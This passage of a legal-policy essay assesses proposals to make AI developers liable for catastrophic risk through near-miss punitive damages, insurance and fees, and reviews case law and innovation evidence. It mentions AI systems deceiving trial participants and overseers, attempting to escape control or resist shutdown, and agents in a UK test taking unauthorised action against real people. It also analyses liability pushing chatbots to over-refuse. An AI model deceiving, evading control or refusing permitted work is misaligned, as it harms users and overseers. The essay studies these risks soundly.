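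Weil told Filan that in almost every state, damages for a death do not include the value of the person's life to that person. The family can sue for what they have lost, and the estate can sue for things like hospital bills. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because there would be no surviving relatives and no bills. Weil doubts that a court willing to accept the rest of his proposal would apply the rule this way, but he would like legislatures to change it because it undervalues deaths in general.

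### Which accidents should count

Many injuries that involve AI are not evidence of catastrophic risk. Weil therefore wants punitive damages to scale with how far preventing the small accident would also have prevented the large one. He measures this with an elasticity. If precautions that halve the expected small harm would also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

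Suppose the system in the trial injured two groups of people equally badly. It deceived one group into taking part and gave the other the wrong dose because of an arithmetic mistake. Preventing the deception would have reduced the risk of catastrophe in proportion, so its elasticity is 1, while correcting the arithmetic would not have changed that risk, so its elasticity is 0. The average is 0.5. In Weil's formula, the first group's compensation therefore counts double and the second group's doesn't count, so the deceived participants receive the whole $2 billion.

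Without this condition, the developer could reduce its punitive damages by correcting the arithmetic. It could also patch the system so that it stops lying to people about clinical trials but is still just as likely to deceive its overseers about something else. Either fix would remove the warning signs without making the system less dangerous. Weil told Filan that this is one of the failures he worries about.

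The condition removes the reward for that kind of patch, but it does not always replace it with a better incentive. If the cheapest way to prevent an accident would have done nothing to prevent the catastrophe, the accident should lead to no punitive damages. Courts would have to impose them for some other accident, and there may not be one. Weil's formula also fails to apply the condition strictly, because it compares injuries only with one another. If preventing any of the possible accidents would do equally little to prevent the catastrophe, every ratio is 1, and the developer still owes the full amount. Courts would then have to reduce the award separately.

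Dividing by the chance of a successful case gives some further protection against developers hiding warning signs. If the developer reduces that chance from 10% to 5% and leaves the catastrophe just as likely, the award rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, and the expected bill is still $2 billion. Weil makes a similar point about his formula: hiding warning signs is not profitable unless the developer can eliminate compensable accidents altogether. But this assumes that the developer can pay the larger award. If it can pay at most $20 billion, reducing the chance to 1% cuts its expected bill to $200 million, and hiding the signs becomes very profitable.

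### Compulsory insurance and a safety fund

Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with a minimum amount that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. If this raised the most that victims could collect from $10 billion to $100 billion, the $20 billion award would be payable and the scheme could cover catastrophes ten times as large. An insurer is also likely to be more cautious than a developer whose leaders dismiss talk of catastrophe. Those leaders would have to persuade an insurer to sell them a policy they could afford, or find enough capital to cover the risk themselves.

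In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) describes how insurance for AI developers might work. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. The insurers would assess the models, since they would lose money if they got the risk wrong. A large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. But an insurer has little to assess if the developer would not have to pay for the harm. Weil and Arnold therefore warn in their 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* that insurance probably will not work without liability.

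Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks. A catastrophe that bankrupts the developer would bankrupt its insurer too, so the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the losses from any catastrophe one of them causes, and having the government cover losses beyond what insurers can bear. Near-miss damages might also help, because an insurer that might have to pay a $20 billion award would need to consider catastrophes when it set premiums. That would work only if the policy covered punitive damages.

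Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurance requirement can still reduce harm if legislators design it narrowly. He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers against catastrophes. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer that covers nobody else.

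Weil's 2024 paper, first titled *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests diverting some punitive damages from the people who sue to an AI safety fund. A developer has the same reason to be careful whoever receives the money. Victims need enough to make a difficult lawsuit worthwhile, but probably not $20 million for a $100,000 injury. The fund could support safety research. Developers tend to neglect this research, even if they pay for the harm they cause, because their competitors can use the results for free.

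### When no small accident comes first

Near-miss damages depend on small accidents happening well before large ones, but they do not require many. Weil told Filan that a system should be likely to have at least one such accident before it causes a catastrophe. If a statute had already announced the rule, there might never be a lawsuit, because developers would take precautions to avoid one. But they would have to believe that a lawsuit was likely without those precautions.

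Filan asked whether the most capable systems would give any warning, since a dangerous system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would probably try to seize control and fail. Others, like the system in the clinical trial, might pursue narrow goals whether or not anyone would catch them. A system might also act too early, before its developer could retrain it to change its goals. He added that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer could not know in advance which version it had.

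These answers are reasonable, but they do not show how often warning accidents would happen, and Weil does not claim to know. He concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such accidents. Elsewhere he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect this problem, but that if it arose, the government might need to approve models before release, as it does with drugs.

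The problem is probably worse for some dangers than others. Criminals who use a model for hacking are likely to carry out many small attacks before anyone manages a huge one, so there should be plenty of cases. A criminal who uses a model to design a contagious virus might fail several times in private, hurting nobody, and then start a pandemic. Near-miss damages may therefore be least useful for engineered pathogens, where the argument for strict liability is otherwise strongest.

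Weil argued in July 2026 that making developers pay for ordinary accidents can make catastrophes less likely even without punitive damages, because the precautions against small and large harms are largely the same. He lists better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, and notes that weak safeguards and failed containment led to OpenAI's July hacking incident. But a developer that pays only for small accidents will buy only as much protection as those accidents justify. A $500 million containment system that would prevent $10 million of ordinary harm and $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm would still look like a bad investment to that developer.

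### Near misses that injure nobody

Some of the most informative near misses may give nobody a reason to sue. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on human vigilance. On 23 October it published a further report on why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did.

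This incident seems at least as informative about large risks as Weil's clinical trial, but it would probably lead to no tort liability. Without damage, there is no compensatory award for a court to add punitive damages to. In Weil's trial example, $10 million of injuries leads to a $2 billion charge.

The case would have been difficult even if someone had been injured. AISI had chosen to allow internet access and turn off the filters, and it says these conditions do not reflect how developers offer their models to the public. A developer could argue that the test revealed little about the risk of releasing its model to the public, and that the tester was responsible for any harm.

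Near misses that injure nobody also increase the award that courts would need in the remaining cases. Suppose a release has a 25% chance of producing a near miss, a near miss has a 20% chance of injuring somebody, and victims have a 40% chance of winning. The chance of a successful case is then 2%, so courts would have to award $100 billion to charge the developer for $2 billion of expected harm. A legislature could let a public agency collect a penalty when nobody is injured, but this would be closer to regulation than to tort law.

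### Estimating the risk

Somebody also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. In Weil's example, the chance is 0.2% and the punitive award is $2 billion. An estimate of 0.02% would reduce the award to $200 million, and an estimate of 2% would raise it to $20 billion.

Weil suggests that, for each way a system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it could. If there was a 10% chance that the system in the trial was capable of escaping human control, and a 2% chance that a capable system would try and succeed, that route would add a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Adding up the harm expected from each route gives a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some routes. Evaluators could also look for general signs of danger, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down.

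These numbers would still depend largely on judgment. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries already do when they set damages for pain and suffering. He argues that juries' estimates can be quite inaccurate as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

That argument holds only if developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but half of juries would award $5 billion and the other half $35 billion. The average award is correct, but if the developer can pay at most $20 billion, victims collect an average of only $12.5 billion. Random jury errors would therefore make developers less careful than they should be, even if those errors average out to zero.

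Trout doubts that developers would respond in the right way even to awards they could pay. He expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. Developers might decide that lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research.

Hanson's "foom liability" is meant to limit the jury's discretion with a checklist of warning signs and a fixed formula. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and treats matters of degree, such as how far a system can improve itself, as yes-or-no questions. He prefers a rough estimate of the right quantity, but he would be happy for a legislature to adopt a simpler formula if researchers found one that approximated that quantity closely enough.

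Dividing by the chance of a successful case would give the jury a second probability to estimate and lead to strange arguments. The less likely the accident was, the larger the award would have to be, so the victims' lawyers would want to show that the accident was a freak event, and the developer would want to show that it was almost inevitable. The developer would hesitate to argue this in a negligence case, where it would sound like an admission of fault, but would have much less to lose by arguing it under strict liability.

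Weil's main reply to doubts about estimating the risk is that every policy for reducing AI risk has the same problem. Regulators also have to judge how large the risk is when they decide how strict to be, and they must do it before release, when they have less evidence than a jury, which can see how one system actually failed.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Weil does not let the jury fully use hindsight. The award should reflect the risk a reasonable person would have estimated at release, with the information the developer had or should have had. An accident makes it more likely that the system was badly flawed, but the developer did not know about the accident when it decided to release the system. Weil would therefore let evaluators use the accident to choose which dangers to study, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were. The accident is useful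 mainly when it exposes something the developer should have known, such as a problem an ordinary test would have revealed. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system tricked sick people may also find it hard to set that knowledge aside.

Trout would charge developers a fee for each large training run instead of waiting for an accident. The government would set the fee each year by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, it would also ask respondents to predict what the others would say, and pay more for answers that were more common than predicted. If the survey put the expected uninsurable harm at $2 billion, the developer would pay $2 billion before training began. The fee would work for dangers that give no warning, and since every developer would pay it, the government wouldn't need to multiply it to make up for cases that never reached court.

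Weil told Filan that he likes such taxes in general and once campaigned for a carbon tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one. The survey would also have to produce a dollar figure without the evidence that an accident provides.

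Regulators who set safety rules can often use a much rougher estimate of the risk than a jury can. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If that chance is 0.02%, the safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm, and if it is 2%, the safeguard prevents $10 billion. The safeguard is worth requiring in either case, so the regulator does not need to decide which figure is right. A jury would have to decide, because the two figures lead to awards that differ by a factor of 100. But the regulator does need to know that the safeguard works, and nobody yet knows what would prevent the failures that worry Weil most.

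## Whether courts could award such damages

A judge would probably not let a jury award $2 billion, even if the jury could estimate the risk in the clinical trial exactly. State law generally reserves punitive damages for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and the U.S. Constitution limits how far an award can exceed the harm. Weil called these barriers "formidable" in 2024. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. His only point about the constitutional limit is that some precedents support awards that are large multiples of the harm.

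### The requirement of malice or recklessness

Under the usual rule, which Ramakrishnan quotes from section 908 of the Second Restatement, courts can award punitive damages for outrageous conduct that shows an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A company is careless if its engineers forget to run a safety test, but reckless if its managers read that the model failed the test and release it anyway.

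Victims can still get punitive damages in a strict liability case if they also prove recklessness. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a boy was severely burned when another car hit the Ford Pinto he was riding in from behind and the Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. He sued under strict products liability, among other claims. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages because there was evidence that Ford's managers had known about the danger and decided against cheap fixes. But victims who have to prove recklessness lose the main advantage of strict liability, which is not having to prove fault.

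The requirement also excludes the developers that matter most to Weil's argument, those that take every known precaution and still leave some risk. Victims could argue that such a developer is reckless because it knows its models might cause a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's own safety research can expose it to punitive damages by showing it knew of a risk. But under the Second Restatement's commentary, recklessness requires a much higher probability of serious harm than negligence does, and the chance of catastrophe in Weil's example is 0.2%. A jury might find the company reckless if it had already seen the system deceive its overseers, but the claim for punitive damages would probably fail if thorough testing had found nothing.

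Weil argues that state courts could extend punitive damages to ordinary negligence and strict liability, because judges created the malice requirement and can change it. Courts can do this only where the requirement is still judge-made. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a statute allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice". If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. Only the legislature can remove the statute's wording, though California's courts can interpret it.

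### The constitutional limit

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment prevents states from taking property arbitrarily, and the Supreme Court has interpreted it to forbid "grossly excessive" punitive damages. The most helpful precedent for Weil is the Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an energy company, had agreed to pay Alliance royalties on oil and gas. It then bought a worthless deed to the same land and sued, hoping to frighten Alliance into accepting lower royalties. Alliance lost only the $19,000 it spent defending itself, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much.

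The Court upheld the award. Justice Stevens, writing for three of the nine justices, reasoned that courts could consider the harm TXO would have done if its plan had worked, which might have been several million dollars. He also quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The state court thought a jury could award thousands of dollars in punitive damages against him. The shooting is a near miss in Weil's sense, though the gunman is obviously reckless.

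Three years later the Court struck down an award for the first time in this line of cases. Ira Gore had bought a new BMW and discovered that the company had repainted it without telling him, which reduced its value by $4,000. An Alabama jury awarded him $4 million in punitive damages, and the state's highest court cut that to $2 million. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), which Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases* reproduces, the Supreme Court held that $2 million was still far too much. It told courts to consider three things:

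- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was;
- the ratio of the punitive damages to the actual or potential harm;
- the civil penalties for comparable misconduct.

In *BMW v. Gore*, the maximum penalty in Alabama for what BMW did was $2,000. The Supreme Court distinguished *TXO*, where it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages, by comparing that award with the loss that Alliance, the company that won it, had narrowly avoided. That comparison gave a ratio of no more than 10 to 1.

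*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) is a bigger problem for Weil. State Farm had refused to settle claims against its customer Curtis Campbell after a fatal road accident, and told him to put his house up for sale when he lost in court. The Campbells won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from State Farm. According to the edited opinion in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, the Supreme Court declined to set a fixed limit but said that few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation was much above single digits. Since $1 million was substantial compensation, the Court thought an equal amount in punitive damages was probably the most the facts could justify.

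Lower courts had some freedom in applying this. Utah's Supreme Court called the remark about equal amounts "words of prediction, not direction", in a passage quoted in Butler's *Piece of Mind: The Utah Supreme Court's Response to Campbell*, and awarded punitive damages of about nine times the compensation. Insurance Journal's *State Farm Loses Supreme Court Appeal over Lawsuit* (2004) reported that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, leaving the $9 million award in place.

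Weil's award of $20 million for $100,000 of harm has a ratio of 200 to 1. The table shows how much of the award would remain at lower ratios.

| Ratio of punitive damages to compensation | Punitive damages per participant | Total for 100 participants | Share of the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | $100,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| 4 to 1 | $400,000 | $40 million | 2% |
| 9 to 1 | $900,000 | $90 million | 4.5% |
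| 200 to 1 | $20 million | $2 billion | 100% |

At a 9 to 1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, a developer with a 10% chance of being successfully sued over a near miss would expect to pay only $9 million in punitive damages for a risk that Weil values at $2 billion. An accident would have to cause about $222 million in harm for punitive damages at that ratio to reach $2 billion, and courts might then insist on a lower ratio because the compensation was already large.

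Increasing the award to make up for cases that never reach court would be even harder to defend. The Supreme Court said in *BMW* that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. But in *State Farm*, when the Utah court defended the $145 million award partly on the ground that the company would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, the Supreme Court replied that this had nothing to do with the harm to the Campbells. Courts might still allow some increase for hidden harm, but almost certainly not one from $2 billion to $20 billion, which would raise the ratio to 2,000 to 1.

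*Exxon v. Baker* (2008) set a stricter limit, but only for maritime law, which federal judges develop themselves. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and polluted the Alaskan coast, the Supreme Court cut the punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, equal to the compensation. The Court wanted awards to be more predictable, and it thought a ratio of 1 to 1 was high enough for conduct that was reckless but not malicious or driven mainly by profit. Courts would have to follow the decision if an AI system ran a ship aground, but outside maritime law they could treat it only as persuasive authority.

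### Whether an imaginary catastrophe harms strangers

Most of the $2 billion in Weil's example reflects risk to people outside the lawsuit. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an obstacle to awarding that part. Jesse Williams died of lung cancer after decades of heavy smoking, and his widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, about 97 times as much. Her lawyer had asked the jury to think about how many other smokers in Oregon had died. The Supreme Court held that a jury cannot use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case.

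Weil could reply that a near miss does not injure anyone outside the case. One of the Court's reasons was that Philip Morris had no chance to defend itself against absent smokers, some of whom might have known that smoking was dangerous. But a developer can bring its own experts to dispute the size of the risk. It is also unlikely to pay twice, because people who were never hurt have no claims of their own.

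The Court's other reason was that a jury would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they had suffered. This objection applies even more strongly to Weil's proposal, because a jury estimating the harm from a catastrophe that never happened would have even less evidence. The Court also said that when judges compare an award with potential harm, they should count only potential harm to the plaintiff.

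Victims might try to satisfy that condition by pointing out that the catastrophe could have killed them too. If a life is worth $10 million, an award of $20 million is only about twice the potential harm to each participant. Stevens reasoned this way in *TXO*, where he did not discount the potential loss for the chance that the scheme would fail. But the company was trying to cause that loss, and the cases refer to harm "likely to result". Even if the catastrophe would have killed every participant, a court would probably multiply the $10 million by the 0.2% chance of catastrophe, which gives $20,000. Adding this to the $100,000 of actual harm reduces the ratio only from 200 to 1 to 167 to 1.

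The decision does leave some room for evidence about near misses. The Court accepted that lawyers may help show how reprehensible conduct was by arguing that it "posed a grave risk to the public", even if it hurt nobody else. A jury could therefore hear that the system might have caused a disaster and choose a larger award within the permitted range. It probably could not follow Weil's proposal and calculate the award from the expected harm to everyone. No court seems to have decided the point for a purely hypothetical disaster.

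The Williams case also shows that an unusually high ratio can survive. Oregon's Supreme Court upheld the award again on a separate point of state law, and in 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Philip Morris's appeal without ruling on whether $79.5 million was too much. But Philip Morris had spent decades misleading smokers about the dangers of cigarettes, and a careful AI developer's conduct would be very different.

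That difference would matter even if a state abolished the malice requirement. Under *State Farm*, courts judging reprehensibility ask whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant disregarded people's safety, whether it acted repeatedly, and whether it acted deceitfully or by accident. The participants in Weil's trial could show physical harm. But the AI system, not the developer, deceived them, and a developer that took every known precaution could describe the harm as an accident. Courts would therefore still have to consider the developer's blame, but as a constitutional question.

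A state also cannot use punitive damages to set policy for the whole country. In *BMW*, Alabama could consider only the interests of its own consumers, although the company had sold repainted cars nationwide. Alabama has about 1.5% of the US population, so if the risk in Weil's example were spread evenly across the country, Alabama's share of the $2 billion would be about $30 million. This limit might matter less to a California court judging a California developer, because the decision to release the model would have been made in the state.

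### State caps and insurance

Many states have lower limits. In Texas, punitive damages usually cannot exceed $200,000 or twice the plaintiff's economic loss plus up to $750,000 of other losses such as pain, whichever is larger. A participant with $100,000 of harm could get no more than $200,000, which is 1% of what Weil's calculation requires. Virginia limits punitive damages to $350,000, and Nebraska does not allow them. California has no general cap, so victims would often prefer to sue there, and developers would have a reason to argue that another state's law applied.

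State insurance rules may be a bigger obstacle to Weil's scheme. Some states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, because a company whose insurer paid would escape the punishment. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), California's Supreme Court refused to make an insurer reimburse a company for punitive damages that the company blamed on the insurer's failure to settle the case earlier. New York also forbids insurance for punitive damages. Tennessee's Supreme Court allowed it in *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters* (1964), partly because it doubted that a ban would make drivers more careful.

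Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and, as Weil recommends, the law makes it carry $100 billion of liability insurance. If a California court ordered it to pay $20 billion in punitive damages, the policy would not cover the award, and victims could collect at most $5 billion. The insurer would owe only the $10 million in compensation, so it would set its premium for accidents of that size and have little reason to consider the risk of a catastrophe. Some companies buy insurance for punitive damages offshore, but a legislature could hardly base a compulsory scheme on policies that its own courts would refuse to enforce.

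The ban makes more sense for damages that punish wrongdoers than for near-miss damages, which are meant to charge even careful developers for risk. A legislature that adopted Weil's scheme would therefore have a good reason to lift the ban.

### Statutes that could replace ordinary punitive damages

A legislature could specify by statute how to calculate near-miss damages. The statute could drop the malice requirement, exempt these awards from the state's cap and allow insurers to pay them. A statute would also reduce one constitutional difficulty, because the Court in *BMW* objected partly that the company had no fair notice of such a large penalty, and it told judges to defer substantially to legislatures about appropriate sanctions. If Congress passed the statute, the limits on one state's power to punish conduct elsewhere would no longer apply.

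*St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919) gives some support to this approach. The railway had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, and an Arkansas statute made it pay her $75, about 114 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because a legislature may base the amount on the wrong to the public instead of the private loss.

However, four years earlier the Court had struck down $6,300 in statutory penalties against a telephone company in *Southwestern Telegraph & Telephone v. Danaher* (1915). As Stevens explained in *TXO*, the Court stressed that the company had acted in good faith, had not been reckless and had not departed from any known standard. A careful AI developer could make the same argument. A statute would therefore weaken the constitutional limit on the size of awards without removing it.

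A statute that directs juries to award "the expected uninsurable harm" would give a developer very little notice of what it might owe. A fixed schedule, such as $1 billion whenever a model evades its monitoring system and injures someone, would give much clearer notice, but a developer would owe the same amount for a slightly dangerous model as for an extremely dangerous one.

Paying part of the award to the state would accomplish less. It would avoid a windfall for the victims but leave the malice requirement in place. It would also do little about the constitutional limit, because that limit protects the defendant, which pays the same total whoever receives it. Oregon already had a law giving the state 60% of punitive damages when *Philip Morris* reached the Supreme Court, and the Court still vacated the award. The state's share might even create a problem under the Eighth Amendment, which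 forbids excessive fines. In 1989 the Court held that this rule does not cover punitive damages when the government has no right to a share, but it left open whether the rule applies when the government does.

A civil penalty would separate the charge from private lawsuits. A public agency could sue after a near miss that injured nobody, such as AISI's cybersecurity test, and the legislature could decide whether to require malice. Courts would have no compensatory award to compare the penalty with, and *Philip Morris* would be less of an obstacle because the agency would be acting for the public.

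The rule against excessive fines would clearly apply, though. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that taking $357,144 from a man was grossly disproportionate when his only offence was failing to report that he was carrying it out of the country. A $2 billion penalty for an incident that hurt nobody would face the same objection, especially if the developer had been careful. The legislature would also have to define an offence, which would require some of the technical rule-making that Weil hopes to avoid.

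A charge on risk before any accident, such as the training fee that Trout proposes, avoids both barriers most completely. It is not a punishment, so it requires neither malice nor a reasonable ratio to somebody's injury. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already charges riskier banks higher premiums for deposit insurance without accusing them of wrongdoing. A state that imposed such a charge would still have to limit it to a fair share of a national company's business, but Congress would not face this limit.

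## What such liability would discourage

A developer that has to pay for all the harm its models do will still be paid for only part of the good, because some of it is an external benefit, which goes to people who do not pay the developer. For example, if a model helps a doctor recognise measles early, the patient's classmates stay healthy without paying the developer. Much of Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability is that a company that bears all the costs of an activity but collects only part of the benefit will do too little of it.

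### A release worth making

The release described earlier would earn a developer $30 million, cost $5 million in care and still leave $40 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would therefore expect to lose $15 million and would hold the model back. If the release also brought $50 million of benefits to others, it would be worth $80 million in total and cost $45 million, leaving society $35 million better off. The developer would still hold the model back because it would collect only $30 million of the total benefit.

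Under negligence, the careful developer expects to make $25 million and releases the model. A court deciding whether the release was reasonable could also count the $50 million.

Negligence has the opposite problem, because it can allow harmful releases when the external benefit is small. In this example, the release is worth making if the external benefit is more than $15 million. If the benefit is only $10 million, the release does $5 million more harm than good, but the developer still goes ahead unless it expects a court to find the release itself negligent. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on how much of AI's value developers fail to collect.

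Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues that if frontier AI does more good than harm, companies should still profit from building it when they have to pay for the harm. That is true only if they can charge for most of the good. Ramakrishnan expects them to be unable to charge for much of it, because general-purpose models have as wide a range of uses as computers or the internet.

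### Doses, diagnoses and code

The objection also applies to smaller decisions than whether to release a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Developers can now control such behaviour fairly well through training examples and written principles. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves may make the chatbot refuse too often.

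Suppose the chatbot answers a million of these questions a year and the developer earns two cents from each, or $20,000. Because the answers prevent accidental overdoses, they are worth $2 each to users and their families, or $2 million. One answer in ten million causes a death, which at $10 million a life is an expected loss of $1 million a year. The answers do twice as much good as harm, but a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $1 million a year in damages to earn $20,000, so it would stop the chatbot from answering these questions.

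Ramakrishnan makes the same point about a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and about a model that writes code a user might use against someone else. He adds that strict liability could affect which markets developers enter. Some users of public chatbots are mentally ill, so a developer might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses.

These examples weaken Weil's proposal less than they seem to, because in most of them the person hurt is the user or the user's patient. Weil is mainly concerned with people who have no dealings with the company. He thinks customers already have some protection because they can switch to a competitor. A rule that covered only harm to outsiders would leave the dose answers to negligence law, but it would still discourage the code, because the victim in that example is a stranger.

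### Whether subsidies would solve the problem

Shavell and Weil both answer that governments should pay for external benefits separately. Shavell wrote in 2018 that strict liability combined with a subsidy is the right response in principle, and Weil has suggested grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that helps people who don't pay for it. In the release example, a $50 million subsidy would raise the developer's expected profit to $35 million, equal to society's gain, though $16 million would be enough to get the model released.

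Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model behaves. If a government paid the developer $5 million a year for its useful work, switching off the dose answers would still save the developer $980,000. To change that decision, the government would have to pay about a dollar for each dose answer. It would also need separate prices for each kind of diagnosis and code, and a way to avoid paying for useless or dangerous answers. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a scheme soon or that an agency could run it well.

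He also considers having the government reimburse developers that lose in court. This would be easier to run, but it would amount to a public compensation fund for people injured by AI, and he sees no reason to make them sue a developer before claiming from it. Full reimbursement would also remove the financial reason to be careful that strict liability is meant to give developers.

His reply is convincing for individual features. A court deciding whether an answer was reasonable also needs a rough idea of the benefits, but only for the few answers that end in a lawsuit. His reply is less convincing for large, rare decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, because a government could more plausibly estimate the benefit and pay for it.

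Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence can also make developers too cautious, since juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. Courts already do this when they think liability would have intolerable consequences for the community.

### If liability covers only catastrophes

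Many of Ramakrishnan's examples do not apply if strict liability covers only catastrophic harm. An overdose or a wrong diagnosis would stay under negligence law, so the developer would have no new reason to restrict answers that could lead to one.

The objection still applies to abilities that could either cause a catastrophe or prevent one. If the flaw-finding model described earlier enabled ten attacks on power grids and prevented thirty, a strictly liable developer would pay for the ten but earn nothing from preventing the thirty unless the power companies paid for the protection.

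Some users would pay, and the developer could sell to them first. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI has asked users to verify their identity to use its models for risky security work. Strict liability would encourage such arrangements, which keep much of the benefit while avoiding much of the danger.

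Strict liability would more strongly discourage developers from publishing a model's weights. That also has a drawback, because published weights let outside researchers examine how a model works and make it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

Developers might also block more requests than they need to. A filter meant to stop people from designing pathogens will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's questions. Anthropic already sends questions on some topics to a less capable model, and the prospect of larger damages would probably lead it to widen the range of topics.

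Insolvency weakens the objection, just as it weakens strict liability as a deterrent. The $40 million of expected harm in the first example came from a 1% chance of $4 billion in harm. A developer worth $1 billion would expect to pay only $10 million, which leaves a profit of $15 million, so it would release the model after all. Near-miss damages are meant to remove this limit on what developers expect to pay. The better they work, the more it matters that nobody pays developers for the external benefits.

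### Evidence from other industries

Economists have measured how liability affects invention in other industries, with mixed results. The clearest evidence that it can harm invention comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after problems with its products. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. In response, large suppliers stopped supplying makers of many kinds of implants.

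Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents also fell among American firms relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere, so a general loss of confidence in implants probably does not explain the result. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any injuries those devices might have caused.

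Like DuPont, frontier developers supply a general-purpose input to many smaller firms. Galasso and Luo mention that large suppliers in AI might avoid risky customers, especially start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. But implants were a small part of DuPont's business, so it lost little by giving them up, whereas selling models is a frontier developer's main business. The implant lawsuits also concerned ordinary injuries. A developer that was strictly liable only for catastrophes would have little reason to refuse a start-up that reads X-rays.

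Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Its patenting did not slow, its other types of product were unaffected, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. An AI developer might find it harder to contain the damage. A firm sued over heart valves can carry on developing hip joints, but a general-purpose model is not divided into such categories, and seven years is a very long time in AI.

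Reducing liability can reduce invention too. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied American states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. There were about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments when a cap was in force. They argue that doctors who fear malpractice suits buy devices that make treatment safer, so a cap reduces demand for those devices. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery, and there was no clear fall among the most valuable patents. By analogy, a hospital that had to pay for its AI system's mistakes might pay more for a reliable system. But the caps mostly changed the liability of people who used the technology, so the result supports liability for companies that use AI more than for those that develop it.

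In a 1993 article, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared what large American manufacturers paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity by 15%, but very high costs reduced it. Firms that invent more may also attract more lawsuits, so this comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect. If the pattern holds for AI, paying for ordinary accidents might encourage safety research, while a $20 billion award for a near miss might discourage research altogether.

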